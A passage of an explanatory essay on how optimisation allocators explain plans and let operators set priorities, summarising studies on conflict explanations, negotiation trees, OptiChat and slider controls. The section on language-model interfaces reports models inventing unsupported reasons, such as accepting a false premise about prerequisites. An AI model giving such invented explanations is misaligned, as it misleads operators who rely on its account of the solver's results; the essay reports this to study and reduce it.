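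When the operator's plan is forbidden, the operator needs to know why, and the reason may be a chain of rules. Lera-Leri and colleagues add the operator's choice to the model, along with a requirement that the new plan score at least as well as the allocator's. They then extract the set of constraints that conflict. If that set includes the score requirement, the operator's plan is possible but worse. If it doesn't, the plan is forbidden. If nothing conflicts, the operator's plan is as good as the allocator's.

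Their main example is a three-year degree plan at an Australian university. A student asks why the allocator didn't put Programming Fundamentals in the fourth semester, which is in spring. No rule forbids this directly. But two later courses require it and run only in spring, so the student could not take either of them until the sixth and final semester. One of the two must come before a compulsory course that runs only in autumn, and by then no autumn semester is left. The conflict involves eight rules besides the student's request, and a list of individual limits would not show how they combine.

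Finding the conflict was usually faster than finding the plan. On a set of standard project-scheduling problems, it took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds for solving the original problem.

A related method looks for a counterfactual explanation, which *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) defines as a minimal change to the model's inputs that would produce the desired outcome. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a resident who asks why a district didn't get a facility and learns that it would have if its population were 10% higher. For (8, 2), the cap would have to be 8 hours, and no change to the weights would be enough. Such an explanation is useful only if somebody can act on it, and a resident can't increase a district's population.

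### What relaxing a constraint would buy

Once the dispatcher knows about the cap, they can consider asking the permit office for more hours. Fellahi's library can be used to estimate the benefit by solving the problem repeatedly with different caps. In the crew-hours case, the best score is 1.711 with a cap of 6 hours, 1.776 with 7 and 1.802 with 8. Raising the cap above 8 adds nothing. The first extra hour brings over 70% of the possible gain, so a dispatcher who expects resistance might ask for only one.

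The military has used a similar idea for more than two decades. The US Air Force's Air Mobility Command transports troops and cargo and refuels aircraft in flight. Its "Barrel Masters" assign aircraft and crews to missions. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *AMC Barrelmaster Scheduling*, they routinely missed chances to use their resources better because of the scale of the task and the time pressure. The institute built the AMC Barrel Allocator to help. When it can't meet every mission's requirements, it generates and compares ways to relax the constraints, according to *Mixed-Initiative Resource Management* (Becker and Smith, 2000).

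Planners can let the Barrel Allocator assign aircraft automatically or choose from options it generates. Its displays arrange the current commitments by mission, by resource and on a map. When an urgent mission arrives, the software keeps most earlier assignments, which makes it easier to see what each option would change. Kramer and Smith (2002) defend this approach in *Optimizing for Change*, arguing that even an optimal solution is of little use to people who can't understand it.

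*Continuous Management of Airlift and Tanker Resources*, by Smith, Becker and Kramer, reports that the airlift version entered the command's planning system as an experimental module in September 2000 and that a tanker module was due in May 2003. This history shows that planners in a demanding setting wanted to compare ways of relaxing constraints, but it doesn't show how much their decisions improved.

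The same kind of comparison would help the dispatcher on the day the three rules conflict. Each option below changes one rule by one hour.

| Change | Best plan (A, B) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Add one crew-hour | (6, 5) | 1.76 |
| Require 4 hours in B instead of 5 | (6, 4) | 1.71 |
| Require 5 hours in A instead of 6 | (5, 5) | 1.61 |

The score doesn't include the price of overtime or the penalty for breaking the contract, so the dispatcher still has to decide. But the dispatcher can tell from each option whom to call about it.

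### Explaining a plan to the people it affects

When an allocator assigns work or desks to people, it often can't grant one person's request because it conflicts with another person's. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that handles a complaint by forcing the request into the plan, changing as little else as possible, and listing who would gain and lose. In one example, Alice asks why her bed is not in a shared storage room. Including it would mean removing Bob's bed. Alice would gain 2 points and Bob would lose 4, so the group would lose 2 points overall.

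In a test of these explanations, 207 computer science students imagined receiving a deliberately unfavourable result in storage, task assignment, wedding seating or vehicle routing. Some received only the sentence "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated." In the storage task, the average wish to complain was 4.32 out of 5 beforehand, 4.11 after the apology and 2.97 after the full list of changes. Satisfaction with the result rose from 1.52 to 2.77 with the full list but barely changed with the apology. Merely receiving an answer had little effect, so the explanation's content mattered.

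In a second study, with 40 participants, the researchers compared their explanations with counterfactual ones. In the storage task, participants felt less desire to complain when given the researchers' explanations (3.05) than when given the counterfactual ones (3.81). In the seating task, there was no real difference.

The method assumes that the allocator can grant the request. The dispatcher's request for 8 hours in A would leave the method with nothing to compare, because the cap rules out every plan that grants it.

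*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca et al., 2022) describes EXPRES, which explains schedules by ranking people's reasons. At the bank J.P. Morgan, an allocator shared out a limited number of office desks after the pandemic closures. The bank ranked employees' requests in strict order, with a minimum number of office days first, then important meetings, then days with close colleagues, then preferred weekdays. In the paper's example, Edith asks why she didn't get a desk on Thursday. EXPRES finds a reason for each of the five people who did, and each reason must rank at least as high as hers. Three people needed the day to reach their minimum, one had a meeting and one had to work with colleagues. The explanation can leave out their names.

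Ten managers and assistants who had used the scheduling tool took more than three minutes on average to write an explanation by hand, and none of their explanations gave a valid reason for every desk. Twenty-eight employees then saw three explanations from EXPRES and three by the managers and assistants, and picked the three they found most satisfying. For a small team's schedule, they chose EXPRES explanations 55 times and human-written ones 29 times. For a larger team's schedule, the counts were 51 and 33.

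### Refuting an objection with a simulated negotiation

In *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?*, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) go further and try to show objectors that their own proposal would leave them no better off. Their allocator, AITA, divides tasks among team members. Each member knows their own cost for each task but has only a rough idea of their colleagues' costs. The paper assumes that AITA knows everyone's costs and how each division of the work would affect the team's performance.

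AITA chooses an allocation by simulating a negotiation. It makes the first offer, and if anyone rejects it, the next member proposes the remaining allocation that is best for them. This continues until everyone accepts an offer or no allocations are left. AITA starts from the last possible offer and works backwards to find what each member would accept at every earlier stage. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which nobody can do better at any stage by changing only their own choice. This allocation is fair in the paper's sense that each person would accept it rather than keep negotiating, but it may not divide the work equally.

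With n people and m tasks there are nᵐ possible allocations, so two people with five tasks have 32, and four people with ten tasks have more than a million, too many for anyone to work through in their head. The paper therefore assumes that a person who sees the allocation considers only alternatives that move a single task to someone else. With two people and five tasks, there are five such alternatives. The person imagines how colleagues would respond, using rough guesses about the colleagues' costs. If this leads to an allocation that would cost the person less, they propose it as a counterfactual.

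AITA responds by showing the person a negotiation tree, a diagram of the offers and refusals that would follow. The tree starts from the person's counterfactual, leaves out the original allocation and uses everyone's true costs. It ends in an allocation whose cost to the objector is at least as high as the original's. In one example, a person with the second and fifth tasks wants to hand over the second, and the tree takes three steps to show that this would not lower their cost. The paper sketches a proof that such a tree always exists. The proof assumes that AITA has the correct costs, so it does not cover an employee whose costs AITA has recorded wrongly.

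#### Whether the tree convinced people

The researchers ran two studies with students. In the first, 38 participants played the less efficient of two cooks sharing three tasks, and the more efficient of two students sharing five tasks in a class project. Those who thought an allocation was unfair picked an alternative and rated three replies to it. One was an unsupported claim that the others would not accept the alternative and that it would not ensure good results. Another gave all the costs for every allocation, and the third was the negotiation tree.

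| Task | Reply | Understandable (1 to 5) | Convincing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Bare assertion | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Cooking | Full disclosure | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Cooking | Negotiation tree | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Class project | Bare assertion | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Class project | Full disclosure | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Class project | Negotiation tree | 3.8 | 4.4 |

In the class project, the tree was the most convincing reply but also the hardest to understand. Full disclosure did as well as the tree with three tasks to divide, but worse with five.

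In the second study, 40 graduate students considered how two researchers should share the work of writing a paper. Those who objected saw only the tree, which they found understandable and moderately convincing. Most participants in all three tasks accepted AITA's allocation as fair, so the ratings come from a minority of two small groups. Participants were also playing roles, and none of them had to do the extra work.

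#### Why some explanations are longer

Zahedi and colleagues also simulated two people dividing five research projects, to see how mistaken beliefs affect the length of the tree. When people underestimated their colleagues' costs, the tree was longer on average, because more alternatives looked acceptable to everyone. People who overestimated those costs expected colleagues to refuse, so they raised no objection. Random errors in both directions therefore had no clear effect on average length. In a simulation with four people, explanations were shorter when each person knew the true costs of more colleagues.

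Underestimating colleagues' burdens has the same effect as a hidden constraint, since the objector believes in a plan that colleagues would never accept. A team could avoid some objections by showing workloads before it announces the allocation. The simulation also suggests that a lack of complaints is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who overestimates colleagues' burdens will accept an allocation that they might question if they knew more.

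### Explanations that help operators find errors

The explanations so far assume that the allocator's model is correct. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that explains plans for teams of robots, allows for data entry errors. When an operator asks why a robot isn't doing a certain task, the system works out a plan in which it does. If that plan is impossible, the explanation shows the robot's abilities alongside the task's requirements. Otherwise, it compares the new plan with the original, leaving out timing differences of less than about 10%.

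The researchers tested CE-MRS on 22 people who supervised a simulated rescue with four vehicles and seven tasks. Each person reviewed six plans, four of which were based on data with five errors, such as a wrong speed or a missing piece of equipment. Half the participants received CE-MRS explanations, and the other half the kind that Zehtabi and colleagues developed. The CE-MRS group corrected 62.7% of the errors, compared with 29.5% for the other group. It also made fewer unnecessary corrections, an average of 1.3 compared with 5.2.

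Much of the advantage came from showing the inputs. When a participant proposed an impossible assignment, the comparison system could only report an error, while CE-MRS displayed the figures that ruled it out. Similarly, a dispatcher who sees "permit limit for A: 6 hours" and remembers that the office raised it to 12 last month can correct the model immediately.

But neither kind of explanation helped people judge whether the finished plan was right. Participants were correct in 18% of cases with CE-MRS and 23% with the alternative. Before seeing any explanation, both groups had judged correctly whether a plan rested on errors about three-quarters of the time. Part of the drop may be because the task became harder, since one leftover error is less noticeable than five. Still, three-quarters of the CE-MRS cases ended with at least one error in the data, and participants usually didn't know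 it.

### Asking a language model

All these methods need someone to turn a question into mathematics, and most dispatchers can't do that. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for this translation. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of OptiChat, which discussed infeasible optimization models with their users. In the later version by Chen and colleagues, users can ask how to make an infeasible problem solvable, look up data, ask how sensitive the result is to a limit, run a what-if query, or ask why the plan doesn't include their own choice.

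For the first four kinds of request, the language model selects a ready-made function and fills in the details, such as which limit to change and by how much. For a "why not" question, it writes a new constraint in code. The solver then calculates the answer to the modified problem, and the language model puts that answer into words.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 172 questions about 24 optimisation models. The best language model they tested, OpenAI's o3, answered 88.9% correctly, usually in under a minute. It did worst on "why not" questions, at 78.4%. Without the ready-made functions, o3's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 33.3% on questions about infeasible problems, and from 94.4% to zero on sensitivity questions. The language models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

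The solver checks the arithmetic but not whether the language model translated the question correctly. In nearly two-thirds of o3's errors, the code ran properly but didn't represent what the user meant. Such an error can still produce the correct score. If the dispatcher asks what would happen if district B needed at least 3 hours, the best score is still 1.71, but it would also be 1.71 if the program set the minimum for district A instead. Chen and colleagues found a few answers that matched the expected score despite a wrong constraint, so they checked the constraints behind the passing answers by hand. An interface could let the operator do the same by displaying the constraint in plain words, such as "at least 3 hours in district B", before the solver runs.

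An answer can also go beyond what the solver found. In one sample conversation, a manager asks why the plan includes two recycling centres instead of one. OptiChat replies that a single centre makes the problem infeasible, which the solver had established, and adds that one centre "might not have sufficient capacity." The solver's result doesn't establish this plausible explanation, because it shows only that no plan exists for the modified problem, not which constraint is responsible.

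Lera-Leri and colleagues reduce this kind of guesswork by extracting the conflicting constraints first. They give the language model the constraints as a graph, in which a line joins any two that involve the same decision. In the degree-planning problem, explanations based on the graph mentioned 84% of the relevant reasons, compared with 64% for explanations based on a list of the same constraints. In project scheduling, the figures were 85% and 69%.

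They also show that a language model can invent a reason when it lacks the solver's analysis. A student asked why Programming Fundamentals wasn't in the third semester, where it would have fit equally well. Given only the plan and the course data, the model didn't correct the assumption in the question and replied that placing the course there would violate the timing of prerequisites. This is a serious risk for operators, because "why not" questions usually presuppose a reason. When the solver finds no conflict, the interface should report that the operator's plan is just as good.

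Other systems explain the plan before anyone asks. *ORPilot* (2026) includes a program that writes a plain-English report after each solution, with the best score, the main decisions and suggestions for the business user. The dispatcher would learn about the cap from such a report only if the program included it among the key findings.

### Too much detail, or too much persuasion

More explanation can make an operator's work worse. In the study described earlier, Cegarra and Hoc found that factory schedulers performed poorly when they had to understand the algorithm itself. Even good explanations can be hard to read. Lera-Leri and colleagues applied a standard readability formula to their explanations, and the ones for degree planning required about 21 years of formal education.

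Longer explanations are sometimes better. The students in the study by Zehtabi and colleagues were more satisfied with the full list of changes than with a single figure for the loss, most clearly in the more complex tasks of seating and routing. A sensible default is to show one line about the constraint that changed the plan most, and to provide prices, alternatives and chains of rules when the operator asks. Operators will need these details more often when they disagree with a plan than when they approve a routine one.

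A harder objection is that an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge the plan. Most of these studies measured whether people felt satisfied or convinced. In the J.P. Morgan study, one of the more popular human-written explanations was only that too many team members had requested Thursday. Employees chose it more often than one of the three EXPRES explanations, although it didn't explain why Edith in particular missed out.

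An allocator can also choose which true explanation to give. In simulations with ten employees, EXPRES found an average of about 20 valid explanations for each unmet request. Pozanco and colleagues suggest that it could cite Alice's work with colleagues instead of a confidential meeting, or pick the reasons Edith would find most convincing. The first choice may be necessary for privacy, but the second would make Edith more likely to accept the schedule even if the bank had ranked everyone's requests badly.

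Fewer complaints are an improvement only if the complaints were unfounded. If the permit for district A has lapsed but the model still applies its limit, the explanation that A has reached its permit limit describes the model correctly. However, the dispatcher would probably drop a justified objection after reading it. Showing the permit's expiry date next to the limit would give the dispatcher a reason to object.

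## Letting the operator set the priorities

A dispatcher who can see the cap on district A may still disagree with the weights the software gives each goal. An override moves today's crews, but tomorrow's plan will come from the same formula. With a priority control, the dispatcher changes the formula by indicating which goals matter most. The software converts those priorities into weights and searches for a new plan.

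### From a control to a set of weights

With a single-choice control, the operator picks the one goal that matters most. The software gives it a large weight and every other goal a small one. Tick boxes let the operator pick several goals, which all get the same large weight. In a ranking, the operator puts the goals in order, and the software uses a rule to turn positions into weights. Sliders let the operator set the weights directly, and the software usually scales them to add up to 1. A template is a named group of saved settings, such as "storm", that the operator can load with one click.

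The type of control limits what an operator can ask for. Suppose the dispatcher has 10 crew-hours and no cap, and wants district A to count four times as much as district B. The right plan is (8, 2). In the table, a selected goal has a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one 0.05, so the dispatcher can't express a four-to-one ratio by selecting goals.

| Control | Setting | Weights (A, B) | Plan (A, B) |
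|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | A | 1.0 and 0.05 | (9.5, 0.5) |
| Tick boxes | A and B | 1.0 and 1.0 | (5, 5) |
| Ranking, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second | A, then B | 0.67 and 0.33 | (6.7, 3.3) |
| Ranking, with the average of all weights that fit the order | A, then B | 0.75 and 0.25 | (7.5, 2.5) |
| Sliders | 80 and 20 | 0.8 and 0.2 | (8, 2) |

Only the sliders produce the plan the dispatcher wants. The dispatcher gives the same information in both rankings, but they lead to different plans because the designers chose different conversion rules. An operator who ranks the goals will rarely see which rule applies.

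A template can hold any weights, but someone has to foresee the situation it is meant for. Clare and colleagues describe Playbook, a system that lets operators direct unmanned vehicles by choosing from ready-made "plays". It worked in an experiment, but they suspect it would be too limiting in a complex mission where conditions keep changing.

### An experiment with four unmanned vehicles

Clare and colleagues tested two of these controls in their simulation of three unmanned aircraft and an unmanned boat. Thirty people, nearly all students, each supervised the four vehicles as they searched for ten moving targets, tracked them, and destroyed the hostile ones when orders allowed it.

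Ten participants worked with a fixed objective that favoured schedules with many high-priority tasks and little time spent by vehicles switching between them. The other 20 could choose among five goals: covering unsearched ground, carrying out the operator's own search requests, tracking known targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten of them had a single-choice control and ten had tick boxes.

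A selected goal had a weight of 1.0 and most unselected goals had a weight of 0.05, a ratio of 20 to 1. Destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 when unselected, which kept the planner from scheduling strikes that nobody had requested. The researchers let operators only turn goals "on" or "off" because people who start from a suggested number tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

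Each participant completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders throughout were to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes. Participants first had to cover as much ground as possible, then search two southern areas. After ten minutes, tracking came first, saving fuel second and destroying hostile targets third. In the last five minutes, destroying hostile targets became a high priority.

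The operator could not express the ten-minute order exactly with either control. Choosing a single goal could cover only the tracking, while ticking all three boxes gave the three goals equal priority.

#### What changed and what did not

The groups did not differ significantly in ground covered, targets found, time spent tracking targets or hostile targets destroyed. Clare's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), gives the results for each mission. The table shows averages over the two missions.

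| Measure | Fixed objective | Single choice | Tick boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Ground covered | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 75% | 80% | 95% |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly after new intelligence | 43% | 70% | 78% |
| Own performance, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.90 | 3.15 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in the plans they created, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
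| Changes to the objective per mission | none possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |

With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. When the orders stayed the same, participants with the fixed objective found 72% of the targets on average, compared with 87% for single choice and 84% for tick boxes. When the orders changed, all three groups found about 90%. Clare and colleagues suggest that frequent new orders may have reminded people of their goals, which would have helped even those who could not change the objective.

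Tick boxes most clearly improved situational awareness, meaning how well people knew what was happening in the mission. The researchers measured it with questions sent by text message and with the relabelling task. They suggest that choosing goals kept the operators more involved. In the mission with changing orders, participants with tick boxes answered one early question in an average of 8.8 seconds, compared with 21.8 seconds for those with the fixed objective. This suggests that the participants with tick boxes had more attention to spare.

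The number of statistical tests in the analysis weakens this evidence. Clare counted about 36, enough to produce one or two false positives by chance. After a standard correction, the improvement in situational awareness is no longer significant, but the higher self-ratings with tick boxes and the difference in how often the two groups changed the objective still are. The best-supported benefit is therefore that people felt they had done better, although the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the planner's plans.

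Participants with the single-choice control changed the objective more than twice as often as those with tick boxes. They had to keep switching because they could emphasise only one goal at a time, and four of the ten complained about this in writing. The single-choice control did suit simple priorities. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching came first, its users found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets, compared with 5.9 for tick boxes and 5.8 for the fixed objective.

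Three participants, all using the single-choice control, destroyed a target while their orders forbade it. Each must have selected the destruction of hostile targets and then approved a launch. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was inexperience, poor training, the design or the constant switching. Three cases are too few to identify the cause, but every extra change to a safety-related setting gives the operator another chance to make a mistake.

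Because the planner's objective was fixed, participants could not tell it that strikes were off limits, and it kept proposing them. The only button for refusing a strike also changed the target's label from "hostile" to "unknown", so participants had to falsify the planner's data to refuse one. All ten pressed the button at least once, and many never restored the label after the orders changed.

#### "A lot is hidden from me"

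One participant who had tick boxes wrote, "I feel like a lot is hidden from me in the decision making", and described having to trick the planner into doing things. Another participant, who had the single-choice control, could not see why the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. Just over half of all participants wanted to assign vehicles to tasks by hand.

Clare suggests that the planner accounted for facts these participants did not notice, such as a vehicle's speed or its need to refuel soon. Ticking "target tracking" raises the reward for tracking but doesn't change those limits. Participants could also drag a task into the schedule as a what-if query, and the planner would try to include it. If the planner failed, they saw that the task remained unassigned but not which limit was responsible. Clare recommends giving the reason whenever the planner can't include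 a requested task.

The participants could therefore change the weights without learning anything about the constraints. They had only about 45 minutes of training and two short missions, so the study can't show whether they would have worked out the constraints after a month. It also can't show whether their confidence would have lasted if the controls had repeatedly failed to produce the plans they expected.

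### A control that has no effect

The crew-hours example shows how a working control can seem broken. Suppose the dispatcher has a slider that sets the weight on A, with the remaining weight going to B. Without a cap, a weight of w sends 10w hours to A. With the cap of 6 hours, A's hours stop increasing once w reaches 0.6.

| Weight on A | Plan without the cap (A, B) | Plan with the cap (A, B) | Shadow price of the cap |
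|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 0 |
| 0.6 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | 0 |
| 0.7 | (7, 3) | (6, 4) | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | (8, 2) | (6, 4) | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | (9, 1) | (6, 4) | 0.125 |

A dispatcher who moves the slider from 0.7 to 0.9 sees no change. The software has accepted the new weight and run a new search, but (6, 4) is still the best plan that satisfies the cap. Only the cap's shadow price has changed. It is higher because loosening the cap would help more now that A matters more.

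The part of the slider that has no effect also varies from day to day. With H hours to divide, the cap binds once w exceeds 6/H. On a 7-hour day the slider works up to about 0.86, but on a 20-hour day only up to 0.3. A dispatcher who doesn't know about the cap will find that the slider works well on quiet days and hardly at all on busy ones, and may report a software fault.

Worse, the dispatcher may keep raising the weight. Suppose a dispatcher who really wants a weight of 0.8 raises it to 0.95, sees no change and leaves it there. Next month the permit office raises the cap to 12 hours. The allocator now returns (9.5, 0.5), which leaves district B with half an hour. By the dispatcher's real priorities, this plan scores 1.66, while the old plan of (6, 4) scored 1.71. Raising the cap made the result worse because the old cap had kept the exaggerated weight from affecting the plan.

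The software could prevent this by checking whether a new weight has changed the plan. If it hasn't, the software could show a message next to the slider, such as "No change: district A is at its permit limit." The dispatcher would then know to call the permit office and return the slider to 0.8. A priority control therefore needs the explanations of binding constraints described in the previous section, ideally shown when the operator uses it.

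### Goals in different units

A control can also mislead when no constraint is involved. Suppose an allocator adds up minutes of delay and dollars of overtime, gives each a weight of 1, and picks the plan with the lowest total. One plan has 30 minutes of delay and $100 of overtime, for a total of 130. Another has 90 minutes of delay and $50 of overtime, for a total of 140, so the allocator picks the first. If a programmer switches the delay to hours without changing the operator's settings, the totals become 100.5 and 51.5, and the allocator picks the second plan.

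The usual remedy is to put every goal on a common scale. In the experiment with the unmanned vehicles, a schedule's tracking score was the share of known targets it covered, and its search score was the share of search requests it covered. Both scores run from 0 to 1, whatever the units.

Shares also have a drawback, which is that the relative weight of the goals changes with the number of targets and requests. With two known targets and ten search requests, covering one more target adds 0.5 to the tracking score, while carrying out one more search adds 0.1 to the search score. If the operator ticks both goals, one target counts as much as five searches. Later in the mission there may be eight targets and two requests, and then one search counts as much as four targets, even though the operator has ticked the same boxes.

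This may explain why, in Clare's thesis, three of the 20 people who could change the objective felt that the planner favoured some selected goals over others, although the researchers had told them all selected goals had equal weight. Clare mentions flaws in the planner as a possible cause but does not reach a conclusion.

### Plans that no weights can reach

Some good plans are out of reach of every slider setting. Suppose a crew can restore power to ten streets in district A or ten in district B. If it divides the day between them, it loses so much time driving that it restores only four in each. The allocator scores a plan as

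w × (streets restored in A) + (1 − w) × (streets restored in B).

The divided day scores 4 whatever w is. Sending the crew only to A scores 10w, and sending it only to B scores 10(1 − w). At least one of these is always 5 or more, so the allocator never chooses the divided day. When the operator moves the slider past 0.5, the plan jumps from one district to the other.

Yet the divided day is Pareto optimal, since each of the other two plans leaves one district with nothing. An operator who thinks both districts should get some help today has a reasonable preference but can't express it with this control. The operator needs a different kind of control rather than more precise sliders. For example, requiring at least three streets in each district would leave the divided day as the only acceptable plan of the three.

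The earlier crew-hours example avoids this problem because its formula gives diminishing returns and lets the dispatcher divide the hours freely. Allocators that assign whole crews or vehicles often can't divide resources as finely, which makes their plans more likely to change abruptly.

### Numbers that people cannot judge

A weight of 0.8 sounds like an instruction to send 80% of the hours to A. With the logarithmic formula used so far, it has exactly that effect. If the formula used square roots instead, the best plan would be the one at which

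0.8/(2√a) = 0.2/(2√b), so √a = 4√b, so a = 16b,

and A would get 9.4 of the 10 hours. If the formula simply multiplied hours by weights, A would get all 10. An operator can't know what 0.8 will do without knowing the formula, and people who plan routes or shifts are rarely the ones who wrote it.

Anchoring adds to the difficulty. If the slider starts at 0.5, an operator who strongly prefers A may stop at 0.65, while one who starts at 0.9 may stop at 0.8. Whoever sets the starting position has some influence over the priorities of everyone who uses the slider.

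The tick boxes in the experiment avoided this problem but were less precise. Clare and colleagues suggest testing intermediate designs, such as ratings of high, medium and low, or a ranking. Another solution is to show the plan as the operator moves the slider. A dispatcher with no opinion on whether the weight should be 0.75 or 0.8 may still have a firm one on whether district B needs two hours or two and a half.

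### Controls for limits as well as goals

The controls described so far change only the weights. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that also lets the operator set constraints. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built it for an operator supervising satellites as they inspect another spacecraft. A neural network proposes each movement, and a separate filter changes it if it would violate limits on variables such as distance, speed, temperature and battery charge.

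The team calls its interface a directability dashboard. Directability means a supervisor's ability to set policies that influence the system during a mission. The team had hoped to let operators weight goals live. In simulation, it had trained a controller that followed an operator's chosen weights and used much less fuel than ordinary controllers while still inspecting well, but the method was not mature enough for the interface.

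Operators choose between controllers trained in advance, some of which save fuel while others act more aggressively. They enter a preference, such as saving time, and the interface shows the path each controller is likely to take. They can then pick a controller or substitute their own plan. Because operators can see the paths, they don't have to interpret weights. Once they have chosen a controller, however, they have few ways to direct it.

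An operator can drag constraints into order of priority, enter a value for each limit, and turn some on or off. A help card explains how the filter enforces each constraint. A planned timeline would show when and why the filter intervened.

Keeping the filter separate from the controller makes a constraint's effect easier to see. For most limits, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. A dispatcher's version would receive the plan (8, 2) and look for the hours a and b that minimise

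(a − 8)² + (b − 2)², with a no more than 6 and a + b no more than 10.

The answer is (6, 2). The screen can show both plans side by side, so the dispatcher sees at once that the cap removed two hours from A. But those two hours go unused, whereas an allocator that includes the cap in its search sends them to B. Its interface could also make the cap's effect visible by showing the plan with and without the cap.

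The space programme's pictures of the dashboard are mock-ups, and Hobbs and colleagues leave tests of its effectiveness to future work. Nobody has yet shown that operators understand the constraints better with the dashboard, or that they set them well under time pressure.

### Better results or only more satisfied operators?

How much control to give the operator also depends on the job. Cummings and Bruni (2010) compared three ways of dividing a military planning task between a person and an automated planner. Such divisions can range from letting the software lead to letting the person lead. None of the three was best on every measure. They conclude that designers should choose by weighing advantages and disadvantages, including the operator's workload and the need for good results.

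Clare and colleagues describe an earlier planner that let users choose and rank the criteria, then adjust the solution by hand. Its results were no better or worse than those of a more manual method, but it took significantly fewer steps. Needing fewer steps could be reason enough for an organisation short of dispatchers to adopt it.

There is stronger evidence that human guidance in general can improve results. Cummings, How and colleagues report in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that people who guided a planner in a similar search-and-track mission improved its performance by up to 50%. But guidance can include deciding where to search, which brings in knowledge the planner lacks, so the finding doesn't show that changing weights would have the same effect.

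#### People accept what they can adjust

Giving people some control can also improve results indirectly, by making them more willing to use good software they would otherwise reject. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2018) asked people to predict how real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model, and could earn more money for accuracy. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

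In the first experiment, with 288 participants, only 32% of people chose to use the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% if they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. Those who could make changes also produced more accurate forecasts, because more of them used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

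| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

The limit made almost no difference to how many people chose the model. They seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much, and they did not use all they had.

In a third experiment, people made ten forecasts, learned how accurate they had been, and chose a method for ten more. Those who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as the 18.2 for people who used the model without changes. The average error was 20.3 for people who chose to adjust the model freely and 24.5 for those who chose to rely on themselves. The adjustments thus added little or no accuracy, and their main benefit was that more people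 used the model.

This finding may not apply directly to an allocator, because the participants were predicting a fact that the researchers could check, and they had no information that the model lacked. A dispatcher, however, may know that a hospital in district A has just lost power. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that tight limits on adjustments may not help when people have important information of their own.

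The size of the adjustment also matters more for an allocator. Suppose the weights are equal and the dispatcher can move the weight on A by only 0.02. The plan changes from (5, 5) to (5.2, 4.8), which gives the hospital's district 12 more minutes. Having this little control might persuade the dispatcher to accept the allocator, but it would barely help the hospital.

#### Controls that do nothing

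If people value small amounts of control, they might also value a control that has no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this on social media feeds in *The Illusion of Control* (2018). People felt more satisfied with their feed when it had a control, whether or not the control worked. When the feed did not match what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

That reaction could keep an operator from noticing a fault. A slider blocked by the cap is an accidental version of the same thing, and a dispatcher who blames their own settings won't ask about the permit.

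Later work suggests the effect is smaller. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 people browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that only shuffled the posts. Having a slider raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the earlier study. Fewer than a third of the participants used their slider, and those who did felt only slightly more in control.

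*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Having a choice rarely made participants feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred, unless choosing actually improved their chances.

These studies involved feeds and simple choices, where a bad result does little harm. Operators who depend on a plan have more reason to notice that a control doesn't work, and more chances to notice over months of use. An ineffective slider is therefore unlikely to keep a company's dispatchers happy for long.

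The company also cannot treat operators' satisfaction as proof that the slider works. It can get better evidence from the allocator's log by checking how often a change in the weights changed the plan, and whether the new plan did better on the goal whose weight the operator had raised. If dispatchers increase the weight on A every week and the plan hardly ever changes, the company should look for a binding constraint before it redesigns the slider.

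## Having the allocator learn the operator's priorities

A dispatcher who can't say whether the weight on district A should be 0.75 or 0.8 may still know at a glance which of two plans is better. An allocator can estimate the dispatcher's weights from the plans the dispatcher accepts and rejects, so nobody has to set them by hand, and the estimate can change as priorities do. But people also accept plans out of trust, and reject them because of limits that aren't in the model, so the estimate's accuracy depends on its assumptions about the reasons for their choices.

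### Updating an estimate after one decision

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) built a learner of this kind for the search mission described earlier, in which a robot recommends either going straight into a site or waiting for an armoured vehicle. The robot has to estimate w, the weight the person puts on health rather than time.

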